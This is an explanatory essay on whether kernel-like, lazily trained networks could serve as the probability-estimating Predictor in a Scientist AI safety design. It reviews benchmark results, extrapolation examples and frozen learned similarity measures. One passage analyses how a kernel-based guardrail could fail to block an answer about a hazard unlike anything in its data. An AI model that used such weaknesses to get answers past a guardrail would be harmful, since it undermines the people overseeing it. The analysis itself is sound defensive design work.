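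Developers can also build knowledge into the kernel. If they knew that the five relevant bits were among a particular ten, they could make the kernel ignore the other 90. This would leave 252 candidate rules, and 1,024 examples, one for each setting of the ten bits, would be enough to learn any of them. In research, though, narrowing 100 possible causes to ten may take most of the effort.

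## How do kernel-like networks perform against networks that learn features?

Parities are an extreme case, and most real data contain regularities that are easier to learn. Researchers have also compared kernels with ordinary networks on photographs, proteins, molecules and text. In the cleanest comparisons, they take one network design, compute its tangent kernel at infinite width, and train the network and the kernel on the same examples.

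### Classifying photographs

Most of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found the first efficient way to compute exact tangent kernels for convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image. They tested a plain version, which keeps track of where each detector responded, and a pooling version, which averages the responses over the whole image. To keep the comparison direct, they left out common training aids such as altered copies of the images. The accuracies on new photographs were:

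| Layers | Plain kernel | Plain network | Pooling kernel | Pooling network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 63.8% |
| 6 | 66.0% | 64.1% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| 11 | 65.9% | 69.5% | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| 21 | 64.1% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 83.3% |

The best kernel was 5.5 percentage points behind the matching network. Kernels beat the shallowest networks, although the plain three-layer network never fit all its training examples, which may explain part of its low score. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but did not improve the kernel's. This fits the results on hierarchical rules, where depth helps because each layer can build on what the previous one learned.

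Pooling raised the kernels' accuracy by 6 to 13 points. It builds in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. A kernel can't learn this from the data but can use it if somebody supplies it.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) examines more closely when kernels win. Kernels beat fully connected networks even after the researchers tuned the networks' training. Each network's predictions depend partly on its random starting parameters, and averaging the predictions of several networks matched the kernels' accuracy. Kernels also beat plain convolutional networks at first, but combining a penalty on large parameters with early stopping raised the networks' accuracy by 10 to 15 points, enough to beat the kernels. Convolutional networks with pooling beat the kernels even without these changes. *A Phase Diagram for Deep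 Learning* (2020) likewise reports that lazy training tends to do better in fully connected networks and feature learning in convolutional ones.

Lee and colleagues found that the kernel from training only the last layer usually outperformed the tangent kernel and took about half as much computation and memory. This is encouraging for Scientist AI because training only the last layer is the case in which a very wide network matches an exact Bayesian posterior and the simple bound on enrichment holds. On these image tasks, choosing the kernel with the better safety argument would therefore not have reduced accuracy further.

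A pooling kernel takes a lot of compute, about 1,200 hours on a graphics processor for all of CIFAR-10. Training the linearization of a network of ordinary width takes less, but it worked badly with pooling. After more than 10 million training steps, the linearized network still got over 10% of its training examples wrong and classified only about 70% of new images correctly. Pooling makes a few of the kernel's eigenvalues much larger than the rest, so lazy training learns most patterns extremely slowly.

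In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the calculation over many machines so they could use much more data than earlier researchers. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with flipped, cropped and recolored copies. Their best kernel reached 91.2% accuracy, then the highest published for a kernel method, while an ordinary network of the same family reached 96.0%. On a newer test set of similar photographs, the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%. The kernel made about twice as many errors as the network on both tests.

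The gap is sometimes smaller. On 100,000 somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes, without altered copies, their kernel reached 44.7%, between the 43.1% and 45.4% of two modern networks. However, the computation needed to compare two images with a pooling kernel grows with the square of the number of pixels. Photographs of the usual size for image classifiers, 224 by 224 pixels, have 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, so each comparison would take 2,401 (49²) times as much computation.

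### How fast the error falls with more data

A difference of a few points at one dataset size says little about what happens with a thousand times more data. For many methods, the error falls roughly as a power of the number of examples n:

error ≈ c × n^(−a)

The exponent a determines how much each tenfold increase in data reduces error. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) reports this exponent for a convolutional network and its tangent kernels, tested on distinguishing dogs from horses in realistic synthetic photographs. It was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width tangent kernel, and 0.185 for the tangent kernel of the actual network at the start of training. Halving the error therefore takes about 10 times as many examples for the network and about 26 times as many for the infinite-width kernel.

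Suppose the network and the infinite-width kernel both have an error of 20% with 1,000 examples. With 100 examples, these exponents would give the kernel an error of 33% and the network 41%. With a million, the kernel's error would be 4.6% and the network's 2.4%, and with a billion, 1.1% and 0.3%. A comparison at a single dataset size could favor either method, so Vyas and colleagues compared exponents. They also found exponents less sensitive to the details of training. When they made the network much narrower or wider, or changed its learning rate moderately, its exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33.

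With 4,000 training examples, widening the network reduced its error at first, but much larger widths raised it towards the kernel's. The rise would make sense if the network were losing its ability to learn features, since its parametrization leads to the kernel limit as width grows.

Fort and colleagues found that freezing a network's kernel after 30 to 90 epochs of training worked about as well as training the network fully, but they tested only one dataset size. Vyas and colleagues also tested kernels from partly trained networks, and one from a network trained on 64,000 examples had an exponent of only 0.097. Its error started lower than the initial kernel's but fell less with additional data. An ordinary network also uses additional data to improve its measure of similarity, and in their experiments this improvement continued up to about a million examples.

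These experiments compare a network with its own tangent kernel, so another kernel might do better. Adlam and colleagues found larger exponents for more elaborate kernels, and the kernels' errors kept falling at a steady rate as the number of examples grew by a factor of 10,000 or more. Kernels can still fall further behind networks that learn features on these tasks.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, explain when this happens. Their model is a simplified network that sees new data at every step, so the number of training steps t also measures how much data it has used. A number β describes how well the initial kernel suits the task, with larger values for easier tasks. In the limit of a very large network, the loss falls as

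t^(−β) with lazy training, and t^(−2β/(1 + β)) with feature learning if β < 1

If β is above 1, feature learning can reduce the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. If β is close to 0, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent, because the tangent kernel keeps growing during training on hard tasks, which speeds up learning. In this model, feature learning doesn't change how the final loss depends on the size of the network.

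When β is above 1, the initial kernel can represent the target with a finite ‖f‖. This is the same measure of how sharply a function can vary that limited the kernel-like guardrail. Bordelon and colleagues report that β is usually below 1 for real datasets. For convolutional networks on synthetic CIFAR photographs, they estimated it at about 0.075. According to their formulas, halving the loss would then take about 10,000 times as many steps with lazy training and about 140 times as many with feature learning. Experiments with handwritten digits matched the predicted exponent. On the photographs, networks that learned features eventually improved faster than predicted.

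Developers could not conclude from a smooth power law alone that a Predictor was kernel-like, because a model that learns features can produce one too. The mathematical theory of such laws still mostly covers linear models and lazy networks, according to *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026). But *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) describes a model that learns features one after another, each in a sudden jump. Its overall error still falls smoothly because there are many small jumps.

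### Proteins, molecules and physical laws

Kernels do relatively well on some scientific data. Adlam and colleagues used one to predict how mutations affect a protein in the shell of a virus that could carry DNA into cells for gene therapy. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured fitness of the variants, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. There are six ways to divide the data into training and test sets, and the comparison was with the best result that an earlier benchmark had reported for any of several methods:

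| Division of the data | Kernel | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-style mutants to designed variants | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Designed variants to natural-style mutants | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| One mutation to several | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Up to two mutations to more | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Up to seven mutations to more | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Low fitness to high fitness | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The kernel's largest lead came when it trained on variants with a single mutation and had to rank variants with several. This may be because the effects of mutations partly add up, and a suitable kernel can easily learn sums of separate effects. Both the kernel and the earlier methods did worst when they trained on poor variants and had to rank good ones, which is closer to what a protein designer needs.

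The same researchers also trained the kernel on 350,000 small molecules to predict the results of many biological tests. They measured average precision, which is high when the active molecules are ranked near the top. The kernel scored 0.265. Two standard networks that also work on the graph of atoms and bonds scored 0.202 and 0.227, while the leading entry on the public leaderboard in January 2023 scored 0.301. The kernel therefore beat ordinary networks of a comparable type but not the most heavily developed ones. It might have done better with more tuning, since the researchers were able to choose its settings on only 2,500 training molecules.

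Molecular energies have several properties that suit kernels. The energy usually changes smoothly as the atoms move, and it stays the same if the whole molecule turns or two atoms of the same element swap places. Training examples often come from expensive quantum-mechanical calculations, so there may be few of them. Chemists can build the swaps into a kernel by averaging it over all the ways of relabeling identical atoms:

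k_sym(x, x′) = average of k(x, πx′) over all relabelings π

The four hydrogen atoms in methane can be relabeled in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so one calculated energy informs the prediction for all 24 arrangements. The same approach works for crystals, which also look the same after certain rotations and shifts. Neural networks can have these symmetries built in too, as with pooling for photographs, so a kernel's advantage comes more from needing little data than from the symmetry.

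Kernels can also be convenient for differential equations because a kernel prediction is a weighted sum, and its derivative is the same weighted sum of the kernel's derivatives. If an equation is linear, such as f″ = −f for an oscillating spring, requiring the prediction to satisfy it at chosen points gives linear equations for the weights. This works well when the solution is smooth, but is harder when the solution has sharp fronts in unknown positions, because a smooth kernel with one fixed width fits either the fronts or the regions between them badly.

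A kernel-like Predictor might therefore do well on questions such as how well a slightly modified protein works, if it received the protein in a suitable form. Adlam and colleagues' kernels compared sequences and molecular graphs using operations designed for those kinds of data. But the Predictor would receive statements in words and symbols, and a similarity measure for statements would not automatically account for the chemistry.

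### Predicting text

There is much less evidence about language. Yang and Hu tested Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" To answer, the method subtracts the list for "man" from the list for "king", adds the list for "woman", and picks the word whose list is closest to the result. Networks that learned features did significantly better than the kernel limit, and the wider they were, the closer their accuracy came to that of the infinite-width network that learns features. The test uses the learned lists directly, so it shows that the kernel limit represents words poorly but doesn't measure how well a kernel can predict text.

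In a more direct test, Bordelon and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer to predict the next word in web text, once with almost fixed features (lazy training) and once with features that could change. They fitted the lazy network's learning curve between one million and three billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Loss fell as a power of the number of tokens, and the exponent was roughly twice as large for the feature-learning network. Doubling the exponent reduces the required increase in data to its square root, so an improvement that takes 10,000 times as many tokens with lazy training takes only 100 times as many with feature learning.

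This was an initial test in an appendix, and the theory matched the measurements only somewhat well, early in training. The transformer was tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained it with plain gradient descent rather than the adaptive optimizers usually used for language models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that feature learning could either strengthen or weaken the advantage of better optimizers, and that exponents from fixed-feature models differ from those of real language models, whose loss falls as a power of the number of parameters with an exponent of only about 0.05 to 0.1. The factor of two could therefore change at larger scale, although no result here suggests that lazy training would catch up.

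Making a language model wider does not necessarily make it kernel-like. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained GPT-2-style transformers at many widths with μP, the parametrization that preserves feature learning. As width grew, the networks' losses, predictions and attention patterns converged towards those of networks that had learned features. For one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles, they converged at widths of around 4,000.

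*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, November 2026) shows that a fixed kernel can still do something that looks like reasoning from context. Each prompt, like those of von Oswald and colleagues, contained L example pairs that follow a hidden linear rule and a new input with d coordinates. The kernels compared whole prompts with each other. The training prompts used only a limited set of rules, and the test was whether the kernel could apply a rule outside that set.

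With few prompts, the kernel predicted as if every prompt followed the average training rule. With about L²d²/2 prompts, it learned approximately this formula, shown here for rules that average to zero:

prediction = d/(L + d + 1) × [y₁(x₁ · x) + … + y_L(x_L · x)]

Apart from the step size, this is the single gradient-descent step that von Oswald's team found in attention layers. It works for new rules because it takes the rule from the prompt. The estimate is about 600 prompts with seven pairs and five coordinates, but 50 million with 100 pairs and 100 coordinates. Turnbull and Simon say that feature learning does the same job more efficiently.

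With far more training, the kernel starts to memorize the training rules and gets worse on new ones. The memorizing solution is the exact Bayesian posterior if the training rules are the only ones possible, and the kernel did well on new rules because it had not yet reached that posterior. More computation can therefore bring an inference network closer to the posterior while making it worse on new rules. Transformers in the same study also generalized first and memorized later, so the problem is not specific to kernels. To avoid it, a Predictor would need training data with much more varied rules, or a world model to generate such data.

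Turnbull and Simon leave natural language to future work, and no one appears to have published a test of a kernel-like network that estimates the probability of natural-language statements. The small transformer is the closest comparison, and it gives some reason to expect that a kernel-like Predictor would need much more data.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what the Predictor has to do. They mostly measure how often an answer is right or how well a list is ordered, not how accurate the probabilities are. None of them tests whether a network can distinguish a fact from someone's claim about it.

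Storage is another obstacle, because it grows with the square of the number of examples. Adlam and colleagues needed about 100 terabytes to store the similarities between five million examples. Three billion examples, one for each token in the small transformer's training, would need 360,000 times as much, or 36 million terabytes. Lazy training of an actual network avoids storing these similarities, but it depends on a finite-width kernel, which did worse than the exact kernel on photographs.

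LawZero could get more direct evidence from the small models it already plans to train. It could train two copies of the same network on its labeled facts and claims, and give one copy a large output scale so that its tangent kernel stays nearly fixed. Comparing the probabilities the two copies assign to new statements, at several dataset sizes, would show how much accuracy the network loses when its kernel stays nearly fixed and whether that loss grows with more data.

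## Could a similarity-based network infer something new to science?

The benchmarks on photographs, proteins and text mostly tested kernels on cases that resembled their training examples, but research also has to deal with less familiar cases. A new case can lie between known ones, like a slight variant of several existing drugs, or outside the range of everything measured so far. Researchers may also need a new theory that changes which cases count as similar, as Newton's did when it explained the Moon's orbit and a falling apple by the same force. The orbits of the planets provide an example of each of these three situations.

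### Predicting Neptune from six planets

Until 1781, astronomers knew of six planets. The distances here are in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun:

| Planet | Distance (AU) | Orbital period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 |

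Suppose a kernel method predicts the period from the distance. It uses a bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 2 AU, exp(−(x − x′)²/8), and starts from a prior guess of 7.5 years, the average of the six periods. The asteroid Ceres orbits at 2.77 AU, between Mars and Jupiter. Ceres has a similarity of 0.82 to Mars and 0.48 to Jupiter, and the method's estimate of its period is within 2% of the true value, 4.6 years.

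Neptune orbits the Sun at 30.07 AU once every 164.8 years. The nearest example is Saturn, about 20.5 AU away, so their similarity is exp(−20.5²/8), or about 10⁻²³. The weighted sum therefore adds almost nothing to the prior guess, and the method predicts 7.5 years.

The six planets do contain enough information for a good prediction. If the method instead learns the logarithm of the period with the kernel (log x)(log x′), its prediction always has the form

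period = distance^b

and the best fit to the six planets is b ≈ 1.5. For Neptune this gives 30.07^1.5, or about 165 years. The formula is Kepler's third law, but the kernel method didn't discover it unaided. Whoever chose the logarithms had already decided that the answer would be a power law, and the data only determined the exponent.

Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, make the same criticism of a common textbook example. A person looks at monthly measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii, notices a rising trend and a yearly cycle, and builds both into the kernel. Wilson and Adams wanted an algorithm to find such patterns, so they fitted a kernel made of ten adjustable waves to the first 200 months. Measurements for the next 301 months stayed within the model's 95% range. Standard kernels fitted the first 200 months equally well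 but extrapolated badly. However, this success depended on letting the data change the kernel, which a kernel fixed before training doesn't allow.

Even the logarithmic kernel works only where its built-in theory applies. Jupiter's moon Io orbits 0.00282 AU from Jupiter, so the formula for planets gives a period of 1.3 hours. Io actually takes 42.5 hours, about 32 times as long. In Newton's theory, the period at a given distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the central body's mass. The Sun is about 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter, and the square root of 1,047 is about 32. No method could have learned this from the six planets, since they all orbit the Sun. But even with data on many moons, a kernel that compares only distances could not use the masses.

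### Straight lines beyond the data

A lazily trained network uses its tangent kernel, and its predictions need not return to the prior guess far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It proves that the prediction of an infinitely wide, lazily trained, two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The prediction's slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε.

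In the experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Networks with other depths, widths and learning rates behaved the same way, so the problem isn't limited to lazy training. For the planets, extending the line through Jupiter and Saturn gives Neptune a period of 113 years, which is much closer than 7.5 years but still about a third too low.

Straight lines are good enough if the true rule is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that the network can then extrapolate correctly if the training data cover every direction. They note that it may extrapolate wrongly when some combinations of features are missing, as in a set of photographs where camels appear only in deserts.

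For other rules, they suggest building the nonlinear part into the network's structure or its inputs. They tested this on objects that attract one another by gravity. A network given only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It did better when they also gave it, for each pair of objects, the mass of one multiplied by their separation and divided by the cube of their distance. Apart from a constant, this is Newton's formula for the pull on the other object, so people supplied the theory here, as they did with the logarithms. The extra input contained no new measurements, but it left the network only nearly linear steps to learn.

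### When "I don't know" is a good answer

A wrong prediction does less damage if it comes with an honest statement of uncertainty. Kernel regression can provide one if the kernel also serves as a covariance, which makes it a Bayesian method called a Gaussian process. Its uncertainty at a new input x is

variance(x) = k(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x)

The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is how much the training examples reduce it. With the bell-shaped kernel, the standard deviation falls to about 6% of its prior value for Ceres but doesn't fall at all for Neptune.

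This seems to suit a cautious Predictor. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio worries most about an AI that is confidently wrong about harm. He distinguishes three errors: overlooking a plausible hypothesis, including an implausible one, and getting the probabilities slightly wrong. The first is the most dangerous, because the overlooked hypothesis may be the one that predicts the harm, and samples from the network will rarely reveal what is missing. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a single pass through a neural network can be brittle on unfamiliar questions. The deployed system can return "no prediction" instead of a probability, which would be a reasonable response to the question about Neptune.

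However, returning to the prior is cautious only if the prior is wide enough. If someone set the prior standard deviation to match the spread of the six known periods, about 12 years, Neptune's true period would lie more than 13 standard deviations from the prediction. The method would practically rule out the true period even while reporting as much uncertainty as its prior allowed.

A guardrail could fail in a similar way, although Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this case. If both queries it compares concern a hazard unlike anything in the data, a bell-shaped kernel returns the same prior value for both, so the guardrail releases the answer. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to check the uncertainty of the estimates as well as their difference.

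The reported uncertainty depends on the kernel as much as the prediction does. The logarithmic kernel allows only one unknown, the exponent, and the six planets determine it almost exactly. The network would therefore predict Io's period with great confidence and be wrong by a factor of 32. In Bengio's terms, the choice of kernel excluded the correct hypothesis before training began.

Another weakness for science is that the variance formula doesn't include the known answers y. With a fixed kernel and noise level, a measurement that contradicts the method's prediction lowers the uncertainty nearby exactly as much as one that confirms it. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and they took the discrepancy as a sign that something was missing. Such an anomaly would change the method's predictions but wouldn't raise its stated uncertainty. The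 method could still show where nobody has measured yet, but people would have to notice and explain the anomalies.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Networks that learn features could in principle find the right quantities themselves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

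They then asked whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's theory. They fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems led to five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

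For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities to a method that looked up the two most similar training examples. It predicted the forces well. Similarity was therefore enough once people had chosen the right quantities to compare. The transformer had failed to learn a suitable comparison from the orbits.

The transformer may still have learned something about its subject. In a related experiment with the board game Othello, networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the legal next moves right. Their training only required them to predict moves, and they seem to have learned about as much of the board as they needed for that. Likewise, a network can predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse, without representing any force.

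Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team represented positions. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting representation. The representations of neighboring positions therefore started out no more similar than those of distant ones, and training only partly corrected this.

Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only the two latest positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9).

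So a general-purpose network can learn to represent the force, but Liu and colleagues gave it a strong hint. They let it see only two positions because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics two successive positions are enough to calculate the next. The network that saw 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so developers who selected the network that predicted orbits best would have chosen Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force. Newton's law might have an advantage if the data also included falling objects, tides and moons, since one law would cover them all, but neither study tested this.

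### Molecules unlike the training examples

Biology offers a test on real data. Co-folding networks, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule bound to it, called a ligand. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 such structures that became public after the networks' training data ended. They matched each one to the most similar training structure, counting two structures as similar only if both had a similar ligand in a similar position within a similar pocket of the protein.

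All four networks in the comparison became less accurate as this similarity fell. A conventional docking program, given the correct protein shape and pocket, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures, so the unfamiliar ones weren't inherently harder. A newer network, Boltz-2, was trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, so more of the test cases had a close match in its training data. But it was no better than its predecessor on cases that still had no close match.

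The least similar cases remain difficult for newer networks. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 29% of 90 ligands in this group, and three other networks predicted 16% to 28%.

Škrinjar and colleagues also tried a very simple similarity method. They placed each new ligand where the ligand sits in the most similar training structure, then made small adjustments. On familiar cases, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, although they used the true structure to choose the best match, and in practice that structure would be unknown. They conclude that the networks largely memorize ligand positions.

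Simple methods can match the networks at predicting how strongly a ligand binds. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) grouped proteins by how many known structures their family had. In families with at most five, the correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.32 for the network Nesso-1 and 0.41 for a simple statistical model that had never seen the family. A method that just looked up similar ligands did about as well as either network they tested.

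A missing input explains part of the difficulty. Without retraining Boltz-2, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues gave it a list of related protein sequences from other organisms, which shows how a protein has varied during evolution. Its success rate at placing ligands rose from 2% to 46% for proteins whose family had no other structure in the reference database, and stayed at 66% for familiar proteins. The sequences gave the network a way to relate an unfamiliar protein to what it had already learned.

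The networks' confidence scores are a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) analyzed 25 predictions per structure from each of seven networks. When some of the 25 were right and others wrong, picking the one with the highest confidence score gave a right answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

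Agreement among the 25 predictions was a better sign that a prediction was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, a score based on agreement ranked the correct one higher 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the confidence score. The agreement score also did better than measures of similarity to the training data. A fixed kernel's uncertainty depends entirely on that similarity, so this result is a reason not to rely on similarity alone, although Broster and colleagues didn't test kernels.

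### How much discovery needs a new theory?

Much useful science concerns cases that resemble known ones. In Runs N' Poses, 75% of the ligands had a similarity score above 50 out of 100 to something in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues note that drug designers often work with series of molecules that share a core and differ only in a few attached groups, so accuracy within such a series is valuable in itself. According to the reviewers of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, co-folding networks predicted binding positions and strengths better than docking did, while docking was better at identifying promising new candidates. The networks failed mainly on rare changes in the protein's shape.

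A kernel-like Predictor could contribute to this kind of work. The protein kernel of Adlam and colleagues did best relative to earlier methods when it had to combine the effects of single mutations. A new combination of known effects can be a discovery if nobody has made that protein before. But Škrinjar and colleagues warn that a slight change in a ligand can make it bind in a different position, and that the networks would probably still predict the familiar position with confidence. A smooth kernel would be prone to the same error.

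Since networks that learn features also fail on unfamiliar orbits and molecules, these failures alone are a weak argument against kernel-like networks. They come from particular networks and don't set a limit on AI research systems that can also generate hypotheses and run experiments. Better networks have already reduced some of these failures. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company, reports that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least similar cases in Runs N' Poses. In the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, the researcher Markus Lill recommends building the laws of physics and chemistry into future models.

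Developers can also build theory into a kernel, but only theory they already know. A network that learns features has a chance of finding a better comparison in the data, as Liu's transformer did when given a hint.

Bengio hopes that an AI approximating the posterior over theories will also find theories no human has thought of. His prior makes theories that build on existing concepts easier to find, because they take fewer words to state than theories that need many new definitions. If the Explainer proposed a new theory, the kernel-like network would only have to evaluate it. But to infer that the mass of the central body explains the difference between Io and the planets, the network would need a kernel that already compared orbits by that mass as well as by distance.

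## Could the similarity measure be learned first and then frozen?

Developers may not know in advance which quantities a kernel should compare, but they could first learn the similarity measure from data, then freeze it and use it to answer questions by kernel regression. Researchers have built several systems like this, though not for Scientist AI, so the conclusions about the Predictor here are extrapolations.

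### Learning which differences count

The simplest version learns only how much each difference between two inputs should count. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, call it a recursive feature machine. It uses the kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)))

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix M weights the differences. The method starts with an M that treats all coordinates equally and fits an ordinary kernel regression f. It then computes the gradient of f at each training input, which lists how strongly the prediction responds to each input coordinate, and replaces M with

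M = average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training inputs

It then refits the regression with the new M and repeats the process for several rounds. Suppose only the first of two coordinates matters. After one round, the gradients at two training inputs might be (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The new M then has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a difference in the first coordinate adds 16 times as much to the squared distance as an equal difference in the second.

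Learning the similarity measure first could help with rules such as the parity of five bits out of 100. If M gave no weight to the other 95 bits, only the 32 settings of those five would be left to learn, and about 130 random examples would usually cover them all. The early rounds are the hard part, because the regression has learned so little by then that its gradients barely favor the right bits.

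Recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy on 121 tabular datasets. The same kernel without a learned M averaged 83.8%, a tangent kernel 82.7%, and ordinary neural networks 79.4%.

People can also read M directly. Radhakrishnan's team put a small star in the corner of photographs of airplanes and trucks, white for one class and black for the other. Over several rounds, the machine's accuracy on new photographs rose from 55.8% to 100%, and M showed that the machine had learned to rely on the star. A guardrail could likewise learn to react to a word that often accompanies danger instead of the danger itself. Developers could see this in M if they knew what each coordinate meant.

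### Arithmetic on a 61-hour clock

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained recursive feature machines on the same kind of task as Lin's small network, but with numbers modulo 61. Accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose to 100% within a few more. The machine fitted its training examples perfectly in every round, so the training error did not reveal the change. But M had been changing gradually throughout. The entries that link the first number to the second came to depend only on the numbers' sum, or only on their difference, modulo 61.

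Once M has this structure, a frozen kernel is enough. Mallinar and colleagues filled in the structure with random numbers, and a standard kernel then learned the task better than the machine that had to find the structure itself. They also proved that, with a suitable matrix for each possible answer and the complete table of sums as training data, kernel regression carries out the same algorithm that earlier researchers had attributed to neural networks. This algorithm turns the numbers into waves, multiplies the waves and reads the answer from the result. Kernel regression can therefore apply a general rule if its similarity measure fits the rule.

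The learning stage can fail unexpectedly. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained the machine on 3,660 of the 3,721 possible sums, leaving out only those that add a number to itself. It got none of the missing sums right. When they removed one more sum at random from the training set, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98% with a bell-shaped kernel. With another kernel, they had to remove 200 sums to reach 91%.

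The original training sums all came in mirror-image pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and removing whole pairs did not help. Synthetic data from a world model could contain similar regularities. A test on randomly chosen questions would not reveal the problem, because a random split breaks the symmetry.

Recursive feature machines also cope poorly with wrong answers in the training data. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) corrupted up to 32% of the training answers. Neural networks stayed above 80% accuracy, but the recursive feature machine was 68 percentage points behind at the highest noise level. Pasternak then froze the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong answers and put a fixed kernel on top. This combination was almost perfect at every noise level and beat the network itself. With a more compact way of writing the numbers, however, it did consistently worse than the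 whole network, which suggests that the later layers had learned something the kernel needed.

### Tables of measurements

Frozen similarity measures have worked best on ordinary tables. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) splits large datasets into groups of at most about 60,000 examples and learns a separate M for each group, so a measurement can matter for some cases and not for others. Compared with 31 other methods, xRFM had the lowest overall error on 100 datasets with numerical answers and ranked third on 200 classification datasets. So on tables, a method whose similarity measure people can read loses little or no accuracy. But people had already chosen the columns in these tables, and choosing them is much of the work in science.

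TabPFN, one of the methods that xRFM was compared with, is the working system most similar to the Predictor. Hollmann and colleagues described its second version in *Nature* in 2025. TabPFN is a prior-fitted network, a transformer that learns from synthetic datasets to give posterior predictions in a single pass. Its developers generate each dataset from a rule drawn at random from a prior, hide some of the answers and train the network to predict them.

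A simple example shows why this leads to the Bayesian posterior. Suppose half of the synthetic coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the network is given one flip and must predict the next. Of the sequences that start with heads, 82% continue with heads (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A network that gets the best average score for its probabilities will assign heads a probability of 82% after seeing heads, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule, although nobody calculated it. The world model in Bengio's 2025 design would train the inference machine in much the same way.

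The prior limits how accurate the network's answer can be. For example, if a real coin always lands heads, the network will never give heads a probability above 90%, however many flips it sees.

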